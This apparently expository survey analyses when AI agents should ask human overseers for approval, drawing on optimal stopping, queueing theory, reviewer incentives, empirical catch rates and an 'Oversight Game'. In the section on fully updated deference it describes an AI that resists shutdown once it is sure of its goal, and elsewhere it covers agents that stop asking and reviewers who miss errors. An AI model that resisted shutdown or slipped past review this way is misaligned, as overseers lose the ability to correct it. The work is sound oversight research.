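Deciding when to stop gathering evidence is an *optimal stopping* problem. According to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory, called sequential analysis, in response to a problem that Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met as wartime analysts at Columbia University. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) treated it as a choice at every stage between taking a final action and making another observation. They solved it explicitly for two actions when every observation has the same cost.

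The solution has two confidence thresholds. The agent acts above the upper one, gives up below the lower one, and asks in between. If the answers are independent and their accuracy is known, the thresholds don't depend on how many questions the agent has already asked, because its current confidence sums up everything it has learned and it can't recover what it spent on earlier questions. The table gives the thresholds for the network fix at q = 0.8.

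| Cost of each question | Leaves the fault alone below | Applies the fix above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 19.2% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 88.1% |
| 5 or more | never asks | never asks |

If each question costs 0.6, an agent that starts out 90% sure a fix is good should keep asking engineers until the yeses lead by one, when it applies the fix, or the noes lead by three, when it gives up. It asks 1.8 questions on average, and its expected payoff after subtracting their cost is 6.6, compared with 5.6 if it may ask only once. The gain comes from good fixes that the first engineer wrongly rejected. The agent applies 98.8% of good fixes instead of 80%, but also 24.7% of bad ones instead of 20%.

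An overseer might object that this plan looks like shopping for approval, since the agent stops asking if the first engineer says yes but asks someone else if she says no. The plan is sound only if the agent's confidence is justified. If only half of its fixes are right, the plan loses 2.7 per fix, whereas obeying the first answer would lose 1.6.

### How many people to ask at once

Wald's agent asks for one answer at a time, which makes sense when waiting costs nothing. But if each answer costs 0.1 and takes four hours, and the backup line costs 0.5 an hour, the network agent does better by asking five engineers at once and following the majority (worth 5.7) than by asking one at a time (worth 4.2).

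Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, let the agent choose how much evidence to buy at each moment. Their agent discounts future payoffs at a rate r, and the cost c(n) of experimenting at intensity n rises faster than n itself, for instance because the best investigators are already busy. While it is still experimenting, the best intensity satisfies

**n × c′(n) − c(n) = r × v**

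where c′(n) is the cost of slightly more intensity and v is the current value of the whole problem, including the option to learn more. The right side is the cost of putting off the decision. If c(n) = n², then n = √(rv), so an agent should investigate three times as hard when the problem is worth nine times as much.

If the alternative to acting is worth 0, as in the network example, v rises with confidence, so the agent should investigate hardest just before it acts, rather than when it is most undecided, and least when it is about to give up. Investigating takes effort, and an impatient agent prefers to put off that effort until it is close to acting. Moscarini and Smith point to drug trials, which get larger from phase to phase, though the US regulator prescribes those phases. Their result suggests that an agent with a promising but risky plan should consult more people as it gets closer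 to carrying it out.

### Long deliberation and close calls

Wald's agent knows how much better one option is than the other, but not which one is better. After three yeses and three noes, the network agent is back at 90% and carries on as if it had never asked. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) studies an agent that is unsure of both. When a lot of evidence leaves the two options level, this agent infers that they are probably about equally good. It then stops gathering evidence, because choosing wrongly would do little harm.

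The expected difference at which it stops shrinks over time, and is approximately

**s⁴ / (2cα²)**

where s is the standard deviation of its remaining uncertainty about each option, α is the noise in the evidence and c is the cost per unit of time. Halving s reduces this threshold by a factor of 16. Quick decisions are therefore more accurate on average than slow ones, provided the agent's prior beliefs are correct. Clear cases settle quickly, while close ones drag on.

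*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends this result to agents that choose which option to study and start with the one they are less sure about. Data on board-game moves in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) also fit the model. But Fudenberg and colleagues prove that almost any pattern of stopping is optimal if the cost of time varies in some particular way, so such data support the model only if that cost is roughly constant.

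It could be dangerous for an agent with human overseers to infer from a long disagreement that the stakes are low. Engineers may disagree about a fix because it makes little difference, or because it is hard to understand and could do serious damage. An agent that learned its prior from cases of the first kind would stop asking too early in cases of the second kind.

### Taking an option without inspecting it

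An agent may also have several possible actions and be able to ask about each. In Martin Weitzman's search problem, a searcher opens boxes at a cost and can take a prize only after seeing it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2014) lets the searcher take a box unopened. *Local hedging for Pandora's box with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) studies this version further.

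With one box left, the decision depends on what the searcher could have instead. Doval defines two cut-offs. Below the *backup value*, the alternative is so poor that the searcher takes the box unopened. Above the *reservation value*, the alternative is so good that the searcher keeps it and ignores the box. Opening the box is worthwhile only between the two. If x is the prize and k is the cost of looking, the cut-offs solve

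**k = E[max(backup value − x, 0)]** and **k = E[max(x − reservation value, 0)]**

For the network fix, suppose asking always gets a correct answer but subtracts 0.6 from the value of the result. The agent then does best to ask when leaving the fault alone is worth between −44 and 9.33. It asks if leaving the fault alone is worth 0, but applies the fix without review if leaving it alone would lose more than 44. At 99% confidence, asking isn't worthwhile whatever leaving the fault alone is worth.

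A good backup also changes what the agent should ask about. In Doval's example, a student can visit either of two schools for 0.25 each. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. If the student may attend only a school he has visited, he should visit A first. If he may enrol unseen, he should visit B first and enrol at A without visiting if B turns out to be worth 0. Similarly, an agent with two plans may do best to ask about the weaker one and keep the stronger one as a backup. It would then sometimes carry out the stronger plan without review.

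### Paying for feedback over many tasks

An answer is worth more when it also applies to later decisions. An agent that is 99% sure of a fix gains 0.5 from a perfect answer, so it doesn't ask if asking costs 0.6. But if it will apply the same fix at 100 sites, and the fix is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, the answer is worth 50. With one site left, the answer is worth 0.5 again, so if the agent asks at all, it should ask early.

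*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work best. The agent receives a reward for every action but sees how large it was only if it gives up some reward to find out, an amount called the query cost. When the agent chooses repeatedly among the same few actions, the best policy is to query for some number of rounds and then never again. If the agent skips a query, it learns nothing new and has fewer rounds left in which to use an answer, so if querying wasn't worthwhile in one round, it won't be in the next.

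An agent that values one question at a time can stop asking too early. Suppose the agent with 100 sites has to rely on engineers who are right 80% of the time. One "no" would lower its confidence from 99% to 96%, and a second would lower it to 86%, so it would still apply the fix. Because the first answer alone can't change its decision, the agent never asks. But three noes in a row would lower its confidence to 61%, and it would not apply the fix. The option to ask up to three engineers is worth about 17.7 over the 100 sites and costs at most 1.8.

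Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how many queries it would take to change which option the agent prefers. The agent keeps querying while the cost of that many queries is below a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to the option it currently prefers. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the alternatives at their best, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

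*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains why several standard learning methods fail completely when an agent is penalised for asking to see its reward. Two common methods have the agent plan as if one particular guess about the world were true, and an agent that assumes it knows how the world works has no reason to ask for feedback. A third learns the long-run value of each action from experience. Because asking to see the reward always lowers an action's score, the agent learns never to ask. A designer who simply penalises an agent for asking may therefore get one that doesn't ask even when the answer is worth the penalty.

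Schulze and Evans instead have the agent plan by simulating possible futures. Their first version also asked for too little feedback, because the simulated agent didn't use the answers it had asked for. They fixed this by letting the simulated agent learn during the simulation, and the new version performed close to optimally on small problems. A good planner also skips feedback that can't affect its choices, such as the reward for a step it must take regardless of its later decisions.

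### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Learning from rewards does not help an agent whose first mistake is fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces a long sequence of situations and never sees its payoffs. At each step it can act by itself or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor would, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

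In general this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. If the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, it never asks about most regions and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough run the risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

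The positive result needs stronger assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. An action she chose in one situation must also be nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action she would choose there, with any loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, but before it takes an action, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If none is close enough, it asks her.

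With these assumptions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls to zero as the number of steps T grows. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). It also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in environments where some actions can't be undone. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate at which it asks both go to zero.

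These rates fall very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the 2025 bound allows questions on about 3% of a million steps when n is 1, but on about 53% when n is 10. Halving the rate takes a run 16 times as long when n is 1 and about four million times as long when n is 10. The bounds are upper limits for particular algorithms, so an agent might need fewer questions, but they don't guarantee much independence in a complicated setting.

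The more useful idea for oversight is probably that this agent asks because a situation is unfamiliar, without calculating what the answer is worth. Overconfidence about its own fixes therefore wouldn't stop it from asking. But it must be able to judge reliably what counts as familiar. The deliberate exception in the network policy is a hard case, because the configuration could look almost identical to dozens that the engineer has approved. Local generalization fails unless the agent's description of the situation includes what makes the exception different.

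### Fully updated deference

All these agents ask less as they learn, which users would want if the agents have learned the right things. The *problem of fully updated deference* is that an agent also stops asking when it is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this as an objection to the research programme behind the off-switch game, led by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes an AI that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about their favourite colour. It has good reason to ask which colour they prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

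The argument begins with an agent that, as in the off-switch game, lets its programmers switch it off because it believes they know the right goal and it doesn't. But the agent would do better to study people until it has learned all it can about the goal, and then pursue that goal itself. After that, it learns nothing new from a veto. Any uncertainty that no observation could remove gives it no reason to defer either, because it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts on the average. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off now, since that would stop it from finishing its study and acting on the results.

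If the agent's final beliefs are correct, its refusal to defer may do no harm. The objection matters because the agent itself can't tell whether they are correct. It can become just as certain when its set of possible goals leaves out the true one as when the set includes it. A later section covers this problem.

One reply is to give the agent broad uncertainty over models, including models of how people's answers relate to what they want, so that it never becomes certain that its main model is right. The argument for this is that any model of human behaviour will probably contain errors. Suppose the network agent's main model gives a fix a 99.9% chance of being right. On that model alone, a perfect answer is worth 0.05, less than the 0.6 lost by asking, so the agent doesn't ask. If it also gives a 5% chance to a rival model on which fixes are right only half the time, the answer is worth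 1.3 and the agent asks. It would ask as long as it gave the rival model at least about a 2.2% chance.

This protection can wear off quickly. After two fixes that turn out well, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of the rival model from 5% to 1.3%, and the agent stops asking. The motive to ask lasts longer if the rival model agrees with the main one about routine fixes and differs only about unusual ones, such as those that touch a deliberate exception. Routine successes are then no evidence against the rival model, so the agent still has a reason to ask before an unusual fix. The designer has to include a model that predicts trouble from the fixes that could cause it, but doesn't have to know which model is right. The agent also has to believe that the overseer's answer would reveal the trouble.

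## One overseer and many requests

So far the engineer has had a fixed response time and a fixed accuracy, but both get worse as more requests reach her. Suppose many agents page her at random times, and each request takes her half an hour on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output. The average wait before she starts on a request is

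**ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × (mean review time)**

where ρ is the share of her time that requests take up, and v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. If v is 1, her mean response time, including the review itself, is 0.5/(1 − ρ) hours. That is 1 hour when she is busy half the time, 5 hours at 90% and 10 hours at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% takes only one extra request every ten hours.

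At an accuracy of 0.9, the network agent should ask if the overseer responds within 6 hours on average, so it keeps asking until she is about 92% busy. But each question also delays the ones behind it. When she is 90% busy, one more question adds about 50 hours of waiting across all the agents, and only 5 of those hours fall on the agent that asks. If every agent loses 0.5 for each hour it waits, the group loses 25 to the extra delay, while her answer is worth 3.0 after the query cost. Once she is more than 71% busy, further questions leave the agents worse off as a group, but agents that consider only their own wait keep asking until she is 92% busy. At that point the losses from delay equal the benefit of her answers, so the agents would do equally well if none of them ever asked.

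Uneven review times also lengthen the wait. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes a person an average of one hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI help. But a few AI errors escape review and need long repairs later, which raises v, the measure of how much task times vary, from 0.10 to 1.25. Waits are then longer with the AI than without it, unless tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour.

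### Agents that can search, work or ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the source of the single-agent thresholds discussed earlier, also studies how several agents should share one person. Each agent has a task with one missing requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase, and some work that doesn't depend on it. In each period the agent can search old records for the requirement, do a unit of work, or wait. A central controller decides which questions to submit and which one the human answers. The human is available in any period with probability a, and then answers at most one question, always correctly. If an agent finds the requirement before the human gets to its question, it withdraws the question.

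Each unfinished task incurs a penalty every period equal to its *delay weight*, which is higher for urgent tasks. Each search also incurs a penalty, as does each question submitted, because it interrupts the human. A further penalty for the human's time applies to each answer, but not if the question is withdrawn.

The agent doesn't know whether the requirement is in the records at all, and each failed search makes that less likely. If it is there with probability p, and a search then finds it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

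**pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)**

In the paper's example, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so the chance starts at 30% and drops to 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five. An agent that has finished its other work and is waiting for an answer should search again if

**chance of success × (answer cost + delay weight/a) > search cost**

because a successful search saves the human's answer and an expected wait of 1/a periods. Here the saving is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 and a search costs 0.1, so the chance must be above 3.3%, which is where the limit of five failed searches mentioned earlier comes from. The cost of submitting the question doesn't appear in this condition because the agent has already paid it. Before asking, the agent can still avoid that cost, so a very high one makes it search longer. At a submission cost of 60 it searches six times before it asks.

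An agent that has other work to do may ask a human sooner, because it can work while the human answers but not while it searches. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the requirement is in the records, a single search settles whether it is, and the human is available half the time. A search costs 0.1 and the other three costs are 1 each. If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first has an expected cost of 3.1 and asking first 3.3. If it has one unit of work left, searching first costs 3.6 and asking first 3.55. The extra work therefore makes asking first the better choice, which raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%.

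Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect. If this agent couldn't search after asking, it would search first, even with work left to do. Being able to withdraw a question lowers the agent's total cost but gives the human more questions to answer. A low number of questions therefore doesn't reliably show that agents are using someone's attention well.

### Which question to answer first

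A simple system would score each question by its own urgency and the chance of finding its answer elsewhere, and the human would answer the highest-scoring question first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no such score always gives the right order. In the paper's example, the human is always available and there are three tasks. Task A has a delay weight of 4 and a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance, and task C has a weight of 0.5 and no chance.

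| Open tasks | Total cost if the human answers A first | Total cost if the human answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B open, the human should answer A, the urgent task, while B's agent searches. Once C is waiting too, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. The human should then answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and free the human for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score calculated from each task alone can't give the right order in both cases.

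The paper estimates how much the two tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing a human. If neither task can find its own answer and neither has work left, this *pairwise price* is the smaller delay weight divided by a. For weights of 4 and 1 and a human available half the time (a = 0.5), the price is 2. The controller adds these prices to the cost of each task on its own and picks the plan with the lowest total.

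The researchers compared the pairwise policy with the exact optimum in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. Its cost was also 18% lower than that of a rule that always asks about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of one that searches once and then asks, and 31% lower than that of one that asks in random order. A policy that planned each task well but ignored the queue did almost as well, with an average gap of 1.24%. The pairwise policy's advantage over it grew with the number of tasks, from a 2.3% lower cost with four tasks to a 12.1% lower cost with 48.

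In a case study, language-model agents chose suppliers for purchases while a scripted human supplied the missing delivery limits. Each of the four settings had ten sets of four tasks. When the human was available a quarter of the time and the cost of searching was high, the pairwise policy had an 11.2% lower cost than the one that ignored the queue. The saving varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 27%, though the model predicted a similar average of 9.4%. When the human was always available and the search cost was still high, the two policies behaved identically. The agents made no mistakes, so the case study tests how questions are coordinated but provides little evidence about agents that misread what they find.

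The model also leaves out the option of acting on a guess. The purchasing agents can only search or wait, but the network agent can act on a guess, an option worth 4, so a long queue can make it stop asking.

### How hard the overseer checks

An overseer with many requests also has to decide how carefully to read each one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI output and wants to minimise the total time spent, including later repairs. Suppose she takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, and is equally likely to spot it in each minute she keeps looking. Fixing an error takes 10 minutes if she finds it and 600 if she doesn't. If an error remains, another minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the probability that an error remains falls to 5/590,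 or about 0.85%.

So 0.85% of requests go through with an error, no matter how reliable the agent is, until the agent's own error rate drops below 0.85% and the engineer stops checking.

| Requests with an error | Minutes spent checking each | Errors she catches | Requests that go through with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
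| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

In the earlier sections, an agent stopped asking for approval as it improved because asking would have been worthwhile only with a more accurate overseer. Here the overseer also becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Her skill is unchanged, but she rightly spends less time reviewing the agent's requests because her time is better used elsewhere.

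An agent can counteract this by asking only about its riskiest actions. If 2% of its actions contain errors and it asks about every action, the overseer spends about 430 minutes on a hundred requests and catches 58% of the errors. If the agent could narrow its requests to a fifth of its actions and still include every error, 10% of its requests would contain errors. She would then spend about 250 minutes and catch 92%. Real agents can't sort their actions that well, but any sorting better than chance helps.

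The result depends on the engineer knowing the true error rate. If she still checks but thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it does, ten times as many errors get through. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked briefs of nine figures each. When Lijo gave the reviewer an error rate a tenth of the real one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the real rate.

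Bartolucci and Vivo use the same rule for finding errors, but add the delay that checking causes for everyone else in the queue. The reviewer then checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

**(congestion cost of her time) / (speed at finding errors × loss from a missed error)**

A longer queue raises the congestion cost, so the overseer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest. In the paper's example, when risky drafts become more common but the arrival rate stays the same, the average wait more than doubles. The overseer becomes more selective, and her threshold for checking a draft rises from a 10.6% chance of an error to 32.9%.

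### Paying people to stay alert

A reviewer who works for someone else may not bear the loss from a missed error, so the employer has to pay them to check carefully. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything does almost as well as one who checks. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*: the pay needed to keep people checking rises as the AI gets more reliable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a firm might respond by dropping oversight and accepting occasional failures, or even by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also presents a formal model of the conflict between better AI and human effort, using recruitment as an example.

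Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of errors at a personal cost of e²/2, and receives R for each task that ends up correct. If the AI errs with probability p, extra effort raises her expected pay at a rate of pR and her cost at a rate of e, so she chooses e = pR. Getting her to catch half of the errors takes an R of 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%. Yin and colleagues show that any other payment based only on accuracy must also grow without limit as p falls, although it may grow more slowly than 1/p.

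Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5, however rare real errors are. The bonuses cost only 0.25 per task on average. The remedy works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones. Planted requests also take up her time. If they added 5% to the load of an engineer who is already 90% busy, her response time would rise from five hours to about nine.

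The impossibility result assumes that pay can't be negative. If an employer could impose a large enough fine for each missed error, it could keep average pay low even with a very reliable AI, at least if reviewers don't mind risk. Few employees would accept such a contract, so the assumption seems reasonable.

### When advice replaces the overseer's own inquiry

An agent usually sends its own assessment with a request, which can lead the overseer to investigate less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a person who receives AI advice and then chooses how much more to learn, with entropy costs like those in rational inattention. In its example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, for which treatment is worth 1, a 60% chance of a condition that treatment makes worse, for which it is worth −3, and a 10% chance of a severe condition, for which it is worth 3.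 No treatment is worth 0.

Without advice, the doctor investigates, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average before subtracting 0.244 for her effort. When an AI always tells her correctly whether the condition is severe, she treats the patient if it is. If it isn't, treatment looks so likely to do harm that further tests aren't worth her effort, so she sends the patient home. Her decisions are then worth 0.300, or 17.6% less, because she no longer finds any of the mild cases that treatment would help.

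The doctor is better off, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the decision quality she loses. This would count as an improvement in the off-switch game, where the agent and the overseer share a payoff that includes the overseer's effort. But patients are worse off, as is anyone else who depends on the doctor's decisions and doesn't share the effort of making them.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower decision quality when there are only two possibilities, as with the simple network fix, which is either good or bad. With three or more possibilities, advice can lower it. Whenever some advice is harmful, making advice steadily more informative can first lower decision quality and then raise it. An agent that reliably rules out one obvious fault could therefore make the engineer less likely to find a subtle one.

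### What people catch in practice

The largest measurement so far comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users to approve individual actions by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

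If the engineer never blocked a good fix but caught only 13.6% of bad ones, her answer would be worth 0.68 to the network agent. That is slightly more than the query cost of 0.6, so asking would be worthwhile only if she responded within about ten minutes. If she caught only 5% of bad fixes, her answer would be worth 0.25, which is less than the query cost, so the agent shouldn't ask even if she would respond instantly.

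Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it sells as part of the product, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people with something to lose may be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual. Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, though that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are safe.

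Reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered randomised study. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up accepted 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, and so blocked about 60%. At that rate, an answer would be worth 3.0 to the network agent. Catch rates of 14% and 60% are too far apart for any single figure to represent human accuracy, so an agent or its designer would need to measure it in the setting where the agent works.

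Some people stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the user's files. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that checking seemed less worthwhile after an AI had succeeded repeatedly, as the incentive models predict. One started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

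Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue would affect an approval system. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending all 125 coding actions to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones. These results follow from the assumed rate of fatigue, and Turan presents them as a reason to study real reviewers. Anthropic's testers also got worse over a session, but they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of their misses, and shorter sessions wouldn't have made them reliable.

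Time pressure affects experts too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that when patent examiners get fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

### How questions make later answers worse

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work lose track of what it is doing, and over time they lose the skills needed to catch its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan the person may not have followed.

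They recommend rotating reviewers, planting known errors, and letting people review related actions in batches. Anthropic's data offer some support for reviewing actions in larger units, since users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, users may reject plans because they want something different, not because they are better at spotting danger in them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology lab, Passi and Singh warn that reviewing every action removes much of an agent's value and that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

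A busier engineer may answer the network agents both more slowly and less accurately. If her accuracy falls steadily from 0.9 when she has no requests to 0.7 when she is always busy, the agents stop adding questions once she is busy about 73% of the time, compared with 92% when her accuracy was fixed. She still answers in under two hours on average, but she is right only 75% of the time, and at that point asking is no better than acting without asking.

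Part of this loop corrects itself. When agents ask less, the queue gets shorter, the engineer has time to read requests properly, and asking becomes worthwhile again. But an agent that has stopped asking gets no evidence that her answers have improved, so it may go on treating her as slow and careless. She also takes longer to regain lost skills than to catch up on lost sleep.

The loop can also continue through training. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals will favour agents whose requests are easy to skim. Reviewers would then scrutinise those requests even less, and their answers would be less useful to the next agent that asks.

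## Games in which the overseer also decides whether to look

Until now the network agent has known whether its engineer would read a request. Suppose instead that she decides each evening whether to stay on call, before she knows whether the agent will page her. Staying on call lowers their shared payoff by 0.5 even if no page comes, and a page lowers it by 0.1. If she is on call, she answers every page immediately and correctly. If she is asleep, the fix goes ahead whether or not the agent pages her. The table shows the shared payoffs.

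| | She goes to bed | She stays on call |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without asking | 4 | 3.5 |
| Agent asks | 3.9 | 8.4 |

The best outcome, worth 8.4, is for her to stay on call and for the agent to ask. But if the agent never asks, she has no reason to stay on call, and if she is never on call, the agent has no reason to ask. Neither can then improve on 4 by changing their choice alone, which makes this outcome a *Nash equilibrium*. The best outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. Which of the two they reach depends on what each expects of the other. The agent should ask if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that she is on call, and she should stay on call if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it will ask.

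### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* extends this choice over many steps. At each step, an unmodified pretrained agent proposes an action. A control layer added to the agent then chooses to *play* (carry out the action) or to *ask*. At the same moment, the overseer chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees; otherwise it goes ahead. The researchers gave her no way to override an agent that plays because they wanted to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

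Their main theorem is about *Markov potential games*. In a Markov game, the players' choices affect both their immediate payoffs and the situation they face next. It is a potential game if a single score, the *potential*, changes by exactly as much as a player's expected total payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. The on-call game is a simple case because the players share a payoff, which can serve as the potential.

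In a potential game, each player's expected payoff equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy. The theorem also requires that the overseer's remainder not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, which means she gets no private benefit from being asked. Under this *ask-burden assumption*, if the agent can switch from asking to playing in some situation without lowering its own expected payoff, doing so doesn't lower hers either.

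The agent's remainder depends only on the overseer's policy, which hasn't changed, so any gain to the agent must come from a rise in the potential. The overseer's payoff is the potential plus her own remainder, and neither has fallen, so her payoff hasn't fallen either. The result also holds for a series of such switches, as long as her policy stays fixed and no switch makes the agent worse off.

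The ask-burden assumption can fail in ordinary ways. An agent that is 99% sure of its network fix gains 0.1 by not asking, because asking lowers its payoff by 0.6 and a perfect answer raises it by only 0.5. Suppose each question also keeps the engineer familiar with the network, which is worth 0.3 to her but isn't part of the agent's payoff. When the agent stops asking, it gains 0.1 and she loses a net 0.2.

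The paper treats its conditions as a specification for designers to meet, and the simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, since anything that benefits the agent benefits the overseer by definition. The paper also describes a version in which the players' rewards differ and the overseer's only correction is to shut the agent down. In that version, the proposed action must be worth at least as much to the overseer as to the agent. This condition excludes the most worrying case, in which the action is worth more to the agent.

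Weaker guarantees remain when the conditions hold only roughly. If the two players' expected payoffs never differ by more than δ, and the agent gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, then the overseer gains as well. Alternatively, each player's reward may consist of a shared part and a private part of at most κ per step. A switch that benefits the agent then costs the overseer at most

**4κ/(1 − γ)**

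where γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's payoff relative to this one's. This limit can be too loose to be useful. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the values in one of the researchers' own experiments, it allows a loss of 200, while a safety violation in that experiment costs 50.

Potential games also appeal to designers because if each player keeps improving its own payoff by small steps, without consulting the other, the pair ends up at or near a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may not be the best one, as with the outcome worth 4 in the on-call game. The researchers prove that if the players share a reward and any safe pair of policies exists, then some safe pair has the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can gain by changing its policy in a way that keeps the pair safe. They don't prove that learning will find that pair.

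### Learning when to ask

In the researchers' experiments, learning did find safe policies. For the first experiment, they trained an agent to cross a grid of 10 by 12 squares and then placed lava at three points on its usual route. The overseer can recognise danger but doesn't know the route, so overseeing replaces the agent's next move with a random safe one. Both players lose 50 if the agent enters lava and 0.1 each time the agent asks or the overseer oversees.

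The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. Starting near 50% probably helped, because each player then had a good chance of finding the other ready to cooperate. Two players that almost never asked or oversaw at the start could have stayed that way.

In a second version, asking carried a penalty of 0.05 for the agent alone, and overseeing carried a penalty of 0.5 for the overseer alone. Violations again fell to zero. The agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer oversaw on about 32%, so at least a fifth of the questions went unread.

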